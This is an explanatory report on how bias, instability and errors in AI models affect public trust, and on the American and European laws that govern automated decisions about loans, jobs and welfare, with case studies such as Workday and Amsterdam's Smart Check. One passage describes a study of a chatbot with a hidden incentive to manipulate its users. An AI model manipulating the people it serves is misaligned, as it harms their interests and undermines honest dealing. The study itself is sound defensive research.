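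The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The type of error made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, so a smaller effect remains possible. People who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

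By contrast, Anthis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Papenmeier and others in which people rated a model as less accurate if it made mistakes on tasks described as easy. Strange errors may therefore affect people's opinion of a model more than how much they will pay to use it.

The evidence on biased errors is weaker. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) classified people's written reactions to a chatbot's factual errors, biased answers and hallucinations, which are invented facts presented as true. Reactions to bias were the most divided. About 40% treated the error as minor, while 19% called it serious, roughly twice the share for either of the other types. Distrust made up 18% of reactions to hallucinations and 9% of reactions to factual errors, but was not among the reported reactions to bias. These shares depend heavily on the examples used, since a mildly stereotyped answer and a biased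 loan refusal would provoke very different reactions.

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports that people who perceived more bias in chatbots used for emotional support also trusted them less and saw fewer benefits. But people who already distrust a chatbot may be quicker to see bias in it. In *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025), experts helped to correct unrepresentative training data, and trust rose significantly only among those with more experience or a better understanding of the system. Because the experts made the corrections themselves, having some control may have raised their trust as much as the reduction in bias did.

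Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested how inconsistency affects trust by showing people either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant effect, but with 19 participants they could have detected only a large one. The interviews suggest that variation can either raise or lower trust. One participant said that frequent disagreement between answers would lower their trust, but also took the variety of facts in the answers as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

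Mistakes lower confidence, but there is little evidence that unexpected behaviour lowers it more than the same number of ordinary mistakes would.

### When lower trust changes use

In the experiments on aversion and on diagrams, people who saw more mistakes used the model less. They were free to choose whether to use it, but in most decisions about people, the person affected has no such choice. A defendant cannot refuse a COMPAS score, and a patient may not know that a risk tool exists. Toreini and colleagues note that people may use an AI service they do not fully trust if they feel they have no alternative.

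People who can stop using a model may also respond in milder ways. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), about 49% of the chatbot users asked said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some said they had begun to question answers more critically, which could make their use safer without reducing it.

In a follow-up to the aversion experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) also found that people will use an algorithm they know makes mistakes if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. The loan officer might accept a score she distrusts if she could adjust it by a few points.

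### What surveys can show

Surveys suggest that many people use AI without much trust in it. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. About 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, trust fell while use grew.

The students in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* were even warier of AI in important decisions. Only 19% trusted AI to make ethical decisions, 16% were comfortable with its use in hiring, and 10% found AI video interviews acceptable. It is unclear whether awareness of bias caused this distrust, because 89% of the students knew that AI can be biased, which left only about 11 of the 100 for comparison. Even in a larger sample, students who knew about bias might differ from the others in other ways, such as how closely they followed the news. Students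 might also distrust AI because they worry about privacy or jobs, or want a person to judge them.

A fall in trust between two surveys may have causes other than bias. Between 2022 and 2025, people learned about biased models, but they also started using chatbots and heard many warnings about job losses. To isolate the effect of bias, researchers would have to tell a randomly chosen group about a model's unequal error rates, then compare that group's later trust and use with those of people who weren't told.

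The interviews with professionals in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) have a related limit, since they are good evidence of what these professionals think but do not measure the public's trust. The interviewees believed that biased AI erodes public confidence, and argued that distrust becomes rational for people who repeatedly experience biased or unexplained outcomes.

### Over-reliance and deserved distrust

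People who don't know a model's flaws may rely on it more than they should, as some British police officers did with face matches. A loan officer who knows only that her model is 94% accurate has no reason to take extra care with its scores for group B.

Losing trust in such a model can correct excessive trust. Suppose the loan officer, deciding alone, is right about 85% of applicants in each group. The model is right about 95.5% of the 9,000 applicants in group A but only 80.5% of the 1,000 in group B.

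| How she decides | Correct for group A | Correct for group B | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model for everyone | 8,595 | 805 | 9,400 |
| Ignores the model for everyone | 7,650 | 850 | 8,500 |
| Ignores the model for group B only | 8,595 | 850 | 9,445 |

If the model's user hears about the bias and abandons the model altogether, she makes 900 more mistakes, but she makes 45 fewer if she distrusts it only where it is weak. The law may restrict the use of different procedures for different groups, however. An applicant in group B would benefit even if the user abandoned the model entirely. Whether lost trust is harmful therefore depends on whose decisions it affects and on what replaces the model.

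The aversion experiments show a similar mixture of correction and harm. People who had seen no results expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had seen only the model's results expected 28%. The model's average bonus implies a true figure of about 18%, so seeing its mistakes made people's beliefs about it more accurate. But those who had seen its results expected their own predictions to be that close 33% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%. They went wrong mainly because they still overestimated their own accuracy after correcting their opinion of the model.

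People may also lose too little trust. In the diagram experiment, someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen should have bid about 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The average bid fell by only six cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, but it suggests that they adjusted their bids too little for the tool's record.

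### Explanations, disclosure and certificates

A useful remedy would make people follow a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues tested two possible remedies by randomly adding an explanation, links to sources, or both to their fictional chatbot's answers. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the chatbot.

| What the chatbot provided | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
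|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, as a remedy should. However, these sources were real and mostly accurate, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links might even do harm by making an answer look more reliable.

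In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and others, cited in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), people quickly lost trust in an automated aid after it made a mistake, but regained some trust and relied on it more when they learned why such mistakes occurred. Relying on the aid more helps if it is better than the person's own judgement, but if the aid is worse, the explanation only makes over-reliance more likely.

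Most research on disclosure tests the effect of telling people that AI was used, without telling them how reliable it is. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which such disclosure consistently lowered trust in the people or organisations that had used AI. The effect may depend on the length of the notice. In an experiment with 40 news readers, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a detailed notice lowered trust but a single line did not. Both led readers to check sources more often, so a short notice may encourage checking without making readers distrust accurate articles.

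Disclosing a specific fault can reduce trust in a more targeted way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed the tactics of a chatbot with a hidden incentive to manipulate its users. People who saw the warnings changed their beliefs less than people who did not, and rated the chatbot as much less ethical (by 0.85 standard deviations) but only moderately less capable (by 0.52). The lower ethics rating was justified, since the chatbot was working against its users. But trust in AI in general also fell, whether or not people had seen the warnings, so one bad chatbot may lead people to trust better ones less than they deserve.

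A certificate, such as the individual fairness certificates that Yadav and colleagues developed for loan applicants, could in principle do better because it describes the model's behaviour precisely. Whether it improves people's judgement depends on how they read it. An applicant might take an individual fairness certificate as proof that the lender does not discriminate, even though it does not rule out discrimination through proxies. Researchers could test this by giving some applicants the certificate alone and others the certificate with a plain statement of what it does not cover, then asking both groups which kinds of unfair treatment it rules out.

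## What the law requires of models that decide about people

American and European laws impose duties on the organisations that build and use models, but no statute bans unexpected behaviour as such. These organisations must treat people equally, give reasons for decisions, keep some systems accurate and robust, and bring reliable evidence to court. A behaviour may breach one duty but not another. For example, if a lender's model refuses an applicant because of a rounding error, the lender may not have discriminated against her, but it must still tell her why. Several of these rules changed in 2026, and legislators replaced or postponed two of the most important shortly before they were due to apply.

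### Discrimination by intention and by effect

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. A lender does this if it deducts points from everyone in group B, or if it adds postcodes to its model to exclude group B. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it causes disproportionate harm, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

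The Supreme Court established the disparate impact theory of discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company could not show that they measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the theory into employment law in 1991. A worker must identify a practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The worker still wins by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met the business's needs equally well with less disparity.

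Identifying the practice could be difficult with a neural network, because nobody can say which of its thousands of weights caused the disparity. But under the 1991 statute, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

A disparate impact case usually starts with a comparison of selection rates. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 set out a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate. If the lender approves 5,400 of its 9,000 applicants in group A (60%) and 420 of its 1,000 in group B (42%), the ratio is 0.70. An employer with these figures would have to justify its model even if the scores were perfectly calibrated, because an unequal outcome can start a case without any statistical bias. Unequal accuracy matters later, because a model that predicts badly for one group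 is harder to defend as necessary.

The law also limits how employers can correct unequal error rates. The 1991 statute prohibits them from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests, so they cannot set a separate threshold for each group, even if doing so would equalize the error rates.

European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

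### Credit after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in American lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets the detailed rules in Regulation B. From 1977, the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. In *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB explains that, in its reading, the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

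The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change, sets out the old and new wording in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The new official commentary still covers neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected attributes, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis. A gap in approval rates is no longer enough under the regulation, so a refused applicant would need evidence of what the lender's staff intended, such as design documents or internal messages.

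The disagreement is about what the Act means. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" listed attributes. The employment and housing statutes also contain broader phrases about otherwise harming a worker's status or making housing unavailable, and the Supreme Court has relied on such phrases to allow disparate impact claims. The Act has no such phrases, which supports the CFPB's reading. But NCLC points out that the Senate committee report on the Act referred to *Griggs*, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting to the effects test. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concludes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

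In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance asked a federal court in Washington to annul the rule. It argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it, and that the agency did not adequately answer more than 60,000 comments. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The case was still pending in August 2026.

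Disparate impact still applies under several other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that it applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans for buying or improving a home. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation, but that would not overturn the Court's decision. The employment rules are in a statute, so no agency can remove them, although a presidential order of April 2025 directed agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Many states also have their own credit laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026.

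The lender's ratio of 0.70 can therefore support a federal claim if the loans are mortgages. If they are car loans, it cannot support a claim under Regulation B as now written, but it might support one under state law.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched American case about biased models is a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected each time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours of an application, according to a 2026 report by Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The plaintiffs say the software learns from employers' existing workforces and can therefore reproduce past bias. Workday denies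 this and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected attributes.

Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case in San Francisco, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to continue. Her main rulings since then have decided who can sue and under which laws:

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | Applicants over 40 may join a preliminary collective action |
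| 6 March 2026 | Job applicants, not only employees, may bring disparate impact claims about age |
| 22 June 2026 | California law can apply to applicants elsewhere, and a disability claim based on proxies may continue |

None of these rulings decides whether the software is biased. The 2025 order applied a lenient standard. Lin found that evidence common to the whole group could show whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, and left Workday free to dispute this later (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The March 2026 ruling could change on appeal, because two federal appeal courts have held that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026).

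The June ruling deals most directly with how models behave. In March, Lin had dismissed one cancer survivor's claim because it did not describe how the software disadvantaged her. The plaintiffs then added an allegation that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin let the revised claim proceed. A plausible description of a proxy was enough at this stage, but to win, the plaintiffs will have to prove that the proxy had the alleged effect.

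In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two different companies built the three challenged features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over did not include it.

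The missing age data shows how not collecting an attribute can make bias harder to prove. Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. People who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected or ignored, so a comparison of all applicants, rather than the plaintiffs' accounts, is needed to show whether rejection rates differed between the two groups of employers.

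Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of early December 2026, no court had found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

### Reasons for a refusal

American lenders must explain refusals even if their models are fair. Regulation B gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further notices when the lender used a credit report. The 2026 rule left Regulation B's notice requirements unchanged.

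For a model that adds up points, the official commentary suggests two ways to find the main reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and a refused applicant scored 45:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
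|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 32 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 17 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Total | 45 | 67 | 65 |

She falls furthest behind on credit history when compared with people who just passed, and on income when compared with all applicants (12 points in each case). The lender may use either method, so it could truthfully give her either one as the main reason. The choice matters to her because she might be able to raise her income within months, while a longer credit history takes years.

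A lender breaches the duty to give reasons if its reasons are vague or false. The evidence is the notice and the model's record of the decision. The duty is hardest to meet with complex models that have no table of points. Predictive multiplicity does not breach it. A lender that uses a model based on credit history can correctly tell an applicant that her history is too short, even if an equally accurate model based on income would have approved her. The lender does not have to mention the income model.

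### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

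The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply to those based "solely" on automated processing, which could have let lenders avoid the limits by having an employee approve every score without looking at it. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant credit.

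In February 2025 the same court ruled that when a person demands an explanation, the company must describe the procedure it actually applied in a way that person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if her income had been 2,000 higher.

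Such an explanation is only useful if the model is stable. If the lender retrains the model before she applies again, the new version might refuse her at the higher income, even though the explanation was accurate when the lender gave it. Proof that a model made the decision and that nobody with authority considered her objection could establish a breach of Article 22. Proof that the decision changed after retraining would not be enough, because the article does not require a model to keep its answers the same.

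The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. One would let companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead.

### Colorado's duty of human review

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 and focuses on notice and review.

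Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a model's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. It covers more than "solely automated" decisions, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. A tool that only summarises an application for a human reader is not covered, provided it does not produce a score or recommendation that influences the result.

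An organisation must tell people in advance that it uses such a model. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the model's role in plain language, and to explain how to find out which kinds of personal data it used. The person can ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data, such as a wrongly entered income, but can't demand that it correct a score or prediction. Someone whose data is accurate therefore can't use this right to fix a badly calibrated score.

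They can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the underlying evidence and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". This rule addresses a weakness seen with the health care tool studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, where doctors could overrule the tool but changed the share of Black patients very little. Breaches will be difficult to prove, however, because a reviewer who agrees with the model 95% of the time may be deferring to it, or the model may be right. An investigator could look at how long reviews take, or give reviewers cases in which the model is known to be wrong.

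The organisation has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become a large exception. The state's attorney general enforces the law and must issue rules on notices and review by 1 January 2027. Individuals cannot sue under the law.

An organisation with a biased model could meet all these notice requirements, but other discrimination laws would still apply to it. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the new law also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of such technology. A software company in a position like Workday's might therefore be unable to pass that cost on to its customers.

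### Accuracy and robustness under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest towards regulating unexpected behaviour directly. It sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including most models that score people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Most of these requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

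Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to reduce them. It must also record its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Recording these assumptions could have exposed the problem with the American health care tool, whose developer used spending to represent medical need.

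Article 10 does not require equal error rates, equal approval rates or any other measure of group fairness. A lender whose model is 95.5% accurate for group A and 80.5% accurate for group B would not automatically breach it. A regulator would need to show that the lender used unsuitable data, failed to look for the gap or did too little about it. The best evidence would be the lender's own records of its tests.

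Those tests often require sensitive data, such as ethnicity, that privacy law restricts. The AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data for detecting and correcting bias when strictly necessary. Regulation 2026/1744 keeps the original safeguards and extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems.

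Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects. Developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data and against adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but sets no number for either. To meet the robustness requirement, a developer would need to know which perturbations to test, how large they may be and what share of decisions must stay the same. Stricter robustness requirements would not always be safer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was provably robust to large changes, so it kept its answer even when people could see that the digit had changed. Bunzel's comparison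 of robust and ordinary models suggests that more robustness can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Article 15 does not say how to trade accuracy against robustness.

The article also does not clearly cover decisions that change after retraining. Two versions of a model that are each 94% accurate could produce different decisions for 400 of 10,000 applicants. The developer could argue that the system performs consistently because its accuracy has not changed. To challenge this, the 400 applicants would need to argue that "consistently" applies to individual decisions.

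Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised European standard, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission requested these standards in 2023, and Regulation 2026/1744 gives their delay as one reason for changing the Act. Among existing international standards on related subjects, ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, describes how to use mathematical proofs to assess a neural network's robustness. It can help a developer carry out and report verification, but it does not set the level of robustness that Article 15 requires.

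### Guidance for American banks

American law has no general counterpart to Article 15. For large banks, the closest equivalent is supervisory guidance on model risk, which three federal regulators rewrote on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

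The guidance recommends that independent experts test a model's assumptions, compare its predictions with real outcomes and keep monitoring it after the bank starts using it. Banks should also examine models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. These checks could reveal several kinds of unexpected behaviour, but only if the bank looks for them. For example, comparing predictions with outcomes for all 10,000 applicants together would confirm the accuracy of 94% but would not show the gap between groups A and B.

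The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Wrongly refusing a reliable borrower in group B costs the bank a little profit. Under this definition, the harm to the borrower counts only if it costs the bank money, for example through a lawsuit.

Banks are not required to follow SR 26-2. The regulators state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act against violations of law or against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing fast. It therefore covers a traditional loan classifier but not a chatbot that reads the same application and recommends a decision, even though the chatbot's answers may be less consistent. Banks have to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves.

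### When a model's output becomes evidence

Before admitting a model's output as evidence, a judge needs to know whether it is reliable enough for the question in the case.

In American federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert witnesses. The party calling an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions a judge can consider, including whether anyone has tested the method, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether other specialists accept it.

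An average error rate can mislead a court. At one threshold in the National Physical Laboratory's tests of British police software, the false match rate was 2.7% overall but 9.9% for Black women. An expert who reported only the average in a case against a Black woman would understate the rate for Black women by more than two thirds. The chance that her particular match was wrong also depends on the size of the database and how likely it was to contain the right person, so it can't be read from the false match rate alone.

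Variation between runs is relevant to whether the expert applied the method reliably. Suppose an expert asks a chatbot how an industry uses a contract term and reports one answer. To find out whether that answer was typical, the other side would need the exact question, the model version and the number of attempts. If the company has since withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the test. Judges who consult chatbots about the ordinary meaning of a word, as Judge Newsom did, are not subject to these checks, because Rule 702 applies to evidence from witnesses and not to a judge's own reading of a legal text.

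Rule 702 also leaves a gap when a party offers a model's output without calling an expert. The party must then meet only the more basic requirement of producing evidence that the system gives accurate results. In August 2025 the federal judiciary's rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's reliability test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to pass that test. It would exempt simple scientific instruments.

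The proposal could stop parties from using software to avoid the questions an expert would face. It might also encourage them to offer complex output that nobody in court can explain, because a judge could admit the output after reading a validation study. The public comment period ended in February 2026. The proposal has not become law, and under the normal timetable for federal rules it could not do so before December 2027. For now, judges must apply the existing rules and may reach different conclusions about similar tools.

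### The loan model and the legal tests

None of the fairness or robustness measures would settle by itself whether the lender's model is lawful. The swap test probably comes closest. If a verifier finds two possible applicants who differ only in sex and get opposite decisions, sex must have affected the model's output, and Regulation B prohibits lenders from using sex to judge creditworthiness. But the two applicants may not be real people, and a real applicant who sued would still have to show that the model had harmed her. Workday says its opponents lack this kind of proof.

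Passing the swap test is weaker evidence in the lender's favour. Proof that race never changes the decision rules out direct use of race, but the lender may still have chosen postcodes to exclude group B, which would be intentional discrimination even under the narrower version of Regulation B. A model that fails the test may also be lawful. Regulation B allows a statistically sound credit score to take age into account, as long as being 62 or over does not count against an applicant, so a model could lawfully approve a 65-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 30-year-old.

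American discrimination statutes do not specify whether a model should have equal false positive rates or equal predictive values across groups, and Chouldechova showed that these two goals often conflict. In a lending case, each side's experts could present the measure that favours their client, and the court would have to decide which one is relevant to the harm.

Robustness test results are also inconclusive. Suppose a 1% change in recorded income reverses the decision for 4% of the lender's test applicants. Under Article 15, a regulator would first have to decide whether 4% is appropriate for a credit model. An American applicant would have no general right to a stable decision. She could complain if the lender gave a false reason for the refusal, but "insufficient income" might be true for someone just below the threshold.

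Legislators have given predictive multiplicity the least attention, but it could be the most useful to a plaintiff. Suppose the loans are mortgages, so that disparate impact applies. The lender approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B, and defends its model as 94% accurate. The applicants' expert then trains an equally accurate model on the same records, but this one approves 59% of group A and 50% of group B, which raises the ratio of approval rates from 0.70 to about 0.85. The second model is evidence that the lender could have met its business need with less disparity. The lender might reply that the new model costs more to run, produces less reliable reasons for refusals or would lose more money on each default. The court would then have to decide whether the two models serve the lender equally well, which depends on more than accuracy.

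## Whether these behaviours keep models out of regulated uses

The claim that unexpected behaviour keeps models out of regulated fields depends on four premises:

1. Models in use treat groups unequally, react to trivial changes or contradict themselves.
2. This behaviour exposes the organisations that use the models to legal penalties.
3. An organisation cannot show in advance that its model complies with the law.
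4. Organisations therefore do without such models.

The first three premises are largely sound, although the legal risk depends on the behaviour. Unequal approval rates can lead to a lawsuit, but hardly any law penalises a decision that changes after retraining. The last premise, about what organisations actually do, is the weakest.

A lender could refuse to adopt a model, delay it until the rules are clearer, restrict it by having staff decide every loan rejection, or withdraw it after a year. Delay and restriction are much weaker evidence than refusal and withdrawal that these behaviours keep models out of regulated uses, because a restricted model is still in use and a delayed one may be soon.

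### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam gave up a model largely because of its bias, and the city released unusually complete records. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, which scored welfare applications so that investigators could concentrate on those likely to contain serious errors. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. To guard against bias, it excluded gender, nationality and age from the model's 15 inputs and tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes.

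Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrongly flagged applicant suffers even if the city later pays the benefit. The city therefore wanted the share of applicants wrongly flagged to be equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
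|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating. With rates that far apart, the city could not have made an imperfect model treat both groups equally on every measure.

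The developers reweighted the training records by nationality, and the gap in the city's chosen measure almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. In internal tests, the new model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications to check.

In the summer of 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better than they were at finding applications worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this to a low threshold. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A higher threshold would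 have reduced the number of people flagged, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, although staff had wanted about another year of testing and no court or regulator had intervened. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a model with enormous bias. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

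This case supports the claim best because officials stopped using a model they could not show to be fair. But they seem to have feared political criticism at least as much as a lawsuit, and the model had also failed at its main task. Some opponents would have rejected even a fair model. In March 2022, two months before the city's first bias test, a council of benefit recipients and advocates asked the city to abandon the project. They argued that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

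### Secrecy in The Hague and Houston

In February 2020 a Dutch court ended the use of SyRI, a system that combined personal data from several government agencies to find people likely to commit benefit or tax fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check. The judges saw a risk of discrimination because the authorities had used SyRI in deprived neighbourhoods, but they could not assess that risk without the indicators. The court would probably have ruled the same way on an unbiased model that was equally secret.

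Secrecy was also decisive in Houston, where the school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and relied on the ratings in dismissals. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected the argument that the ratings were too irrational to be constitutional, but let the teachers' claim about fair procedure go to trial because SAS kept its formula secret and teachers could not verify their own scores. That October the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers over scores they could not verify.

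The Houston software had its own instability. The district had told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's scores. The judge counted this against the district because it made mistakes harder to correct, but did not hold that scores must be stable.

Bias played a larger part in Amazon's decision to abandon an experimental tool for ranking job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's". Engineers made the tool neutral to the terms they found, but could not be sure it would not find other proxies for gender. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, sometimes almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. As in Amsterdam, the tool was biased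 and also performed poorly, and it is hard to say whether either problem alone would have been enough to end the project.

### Models that stayed in use

Organisations have also kept biased models for years. The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or migrants' children. Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Amsterdam had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors.

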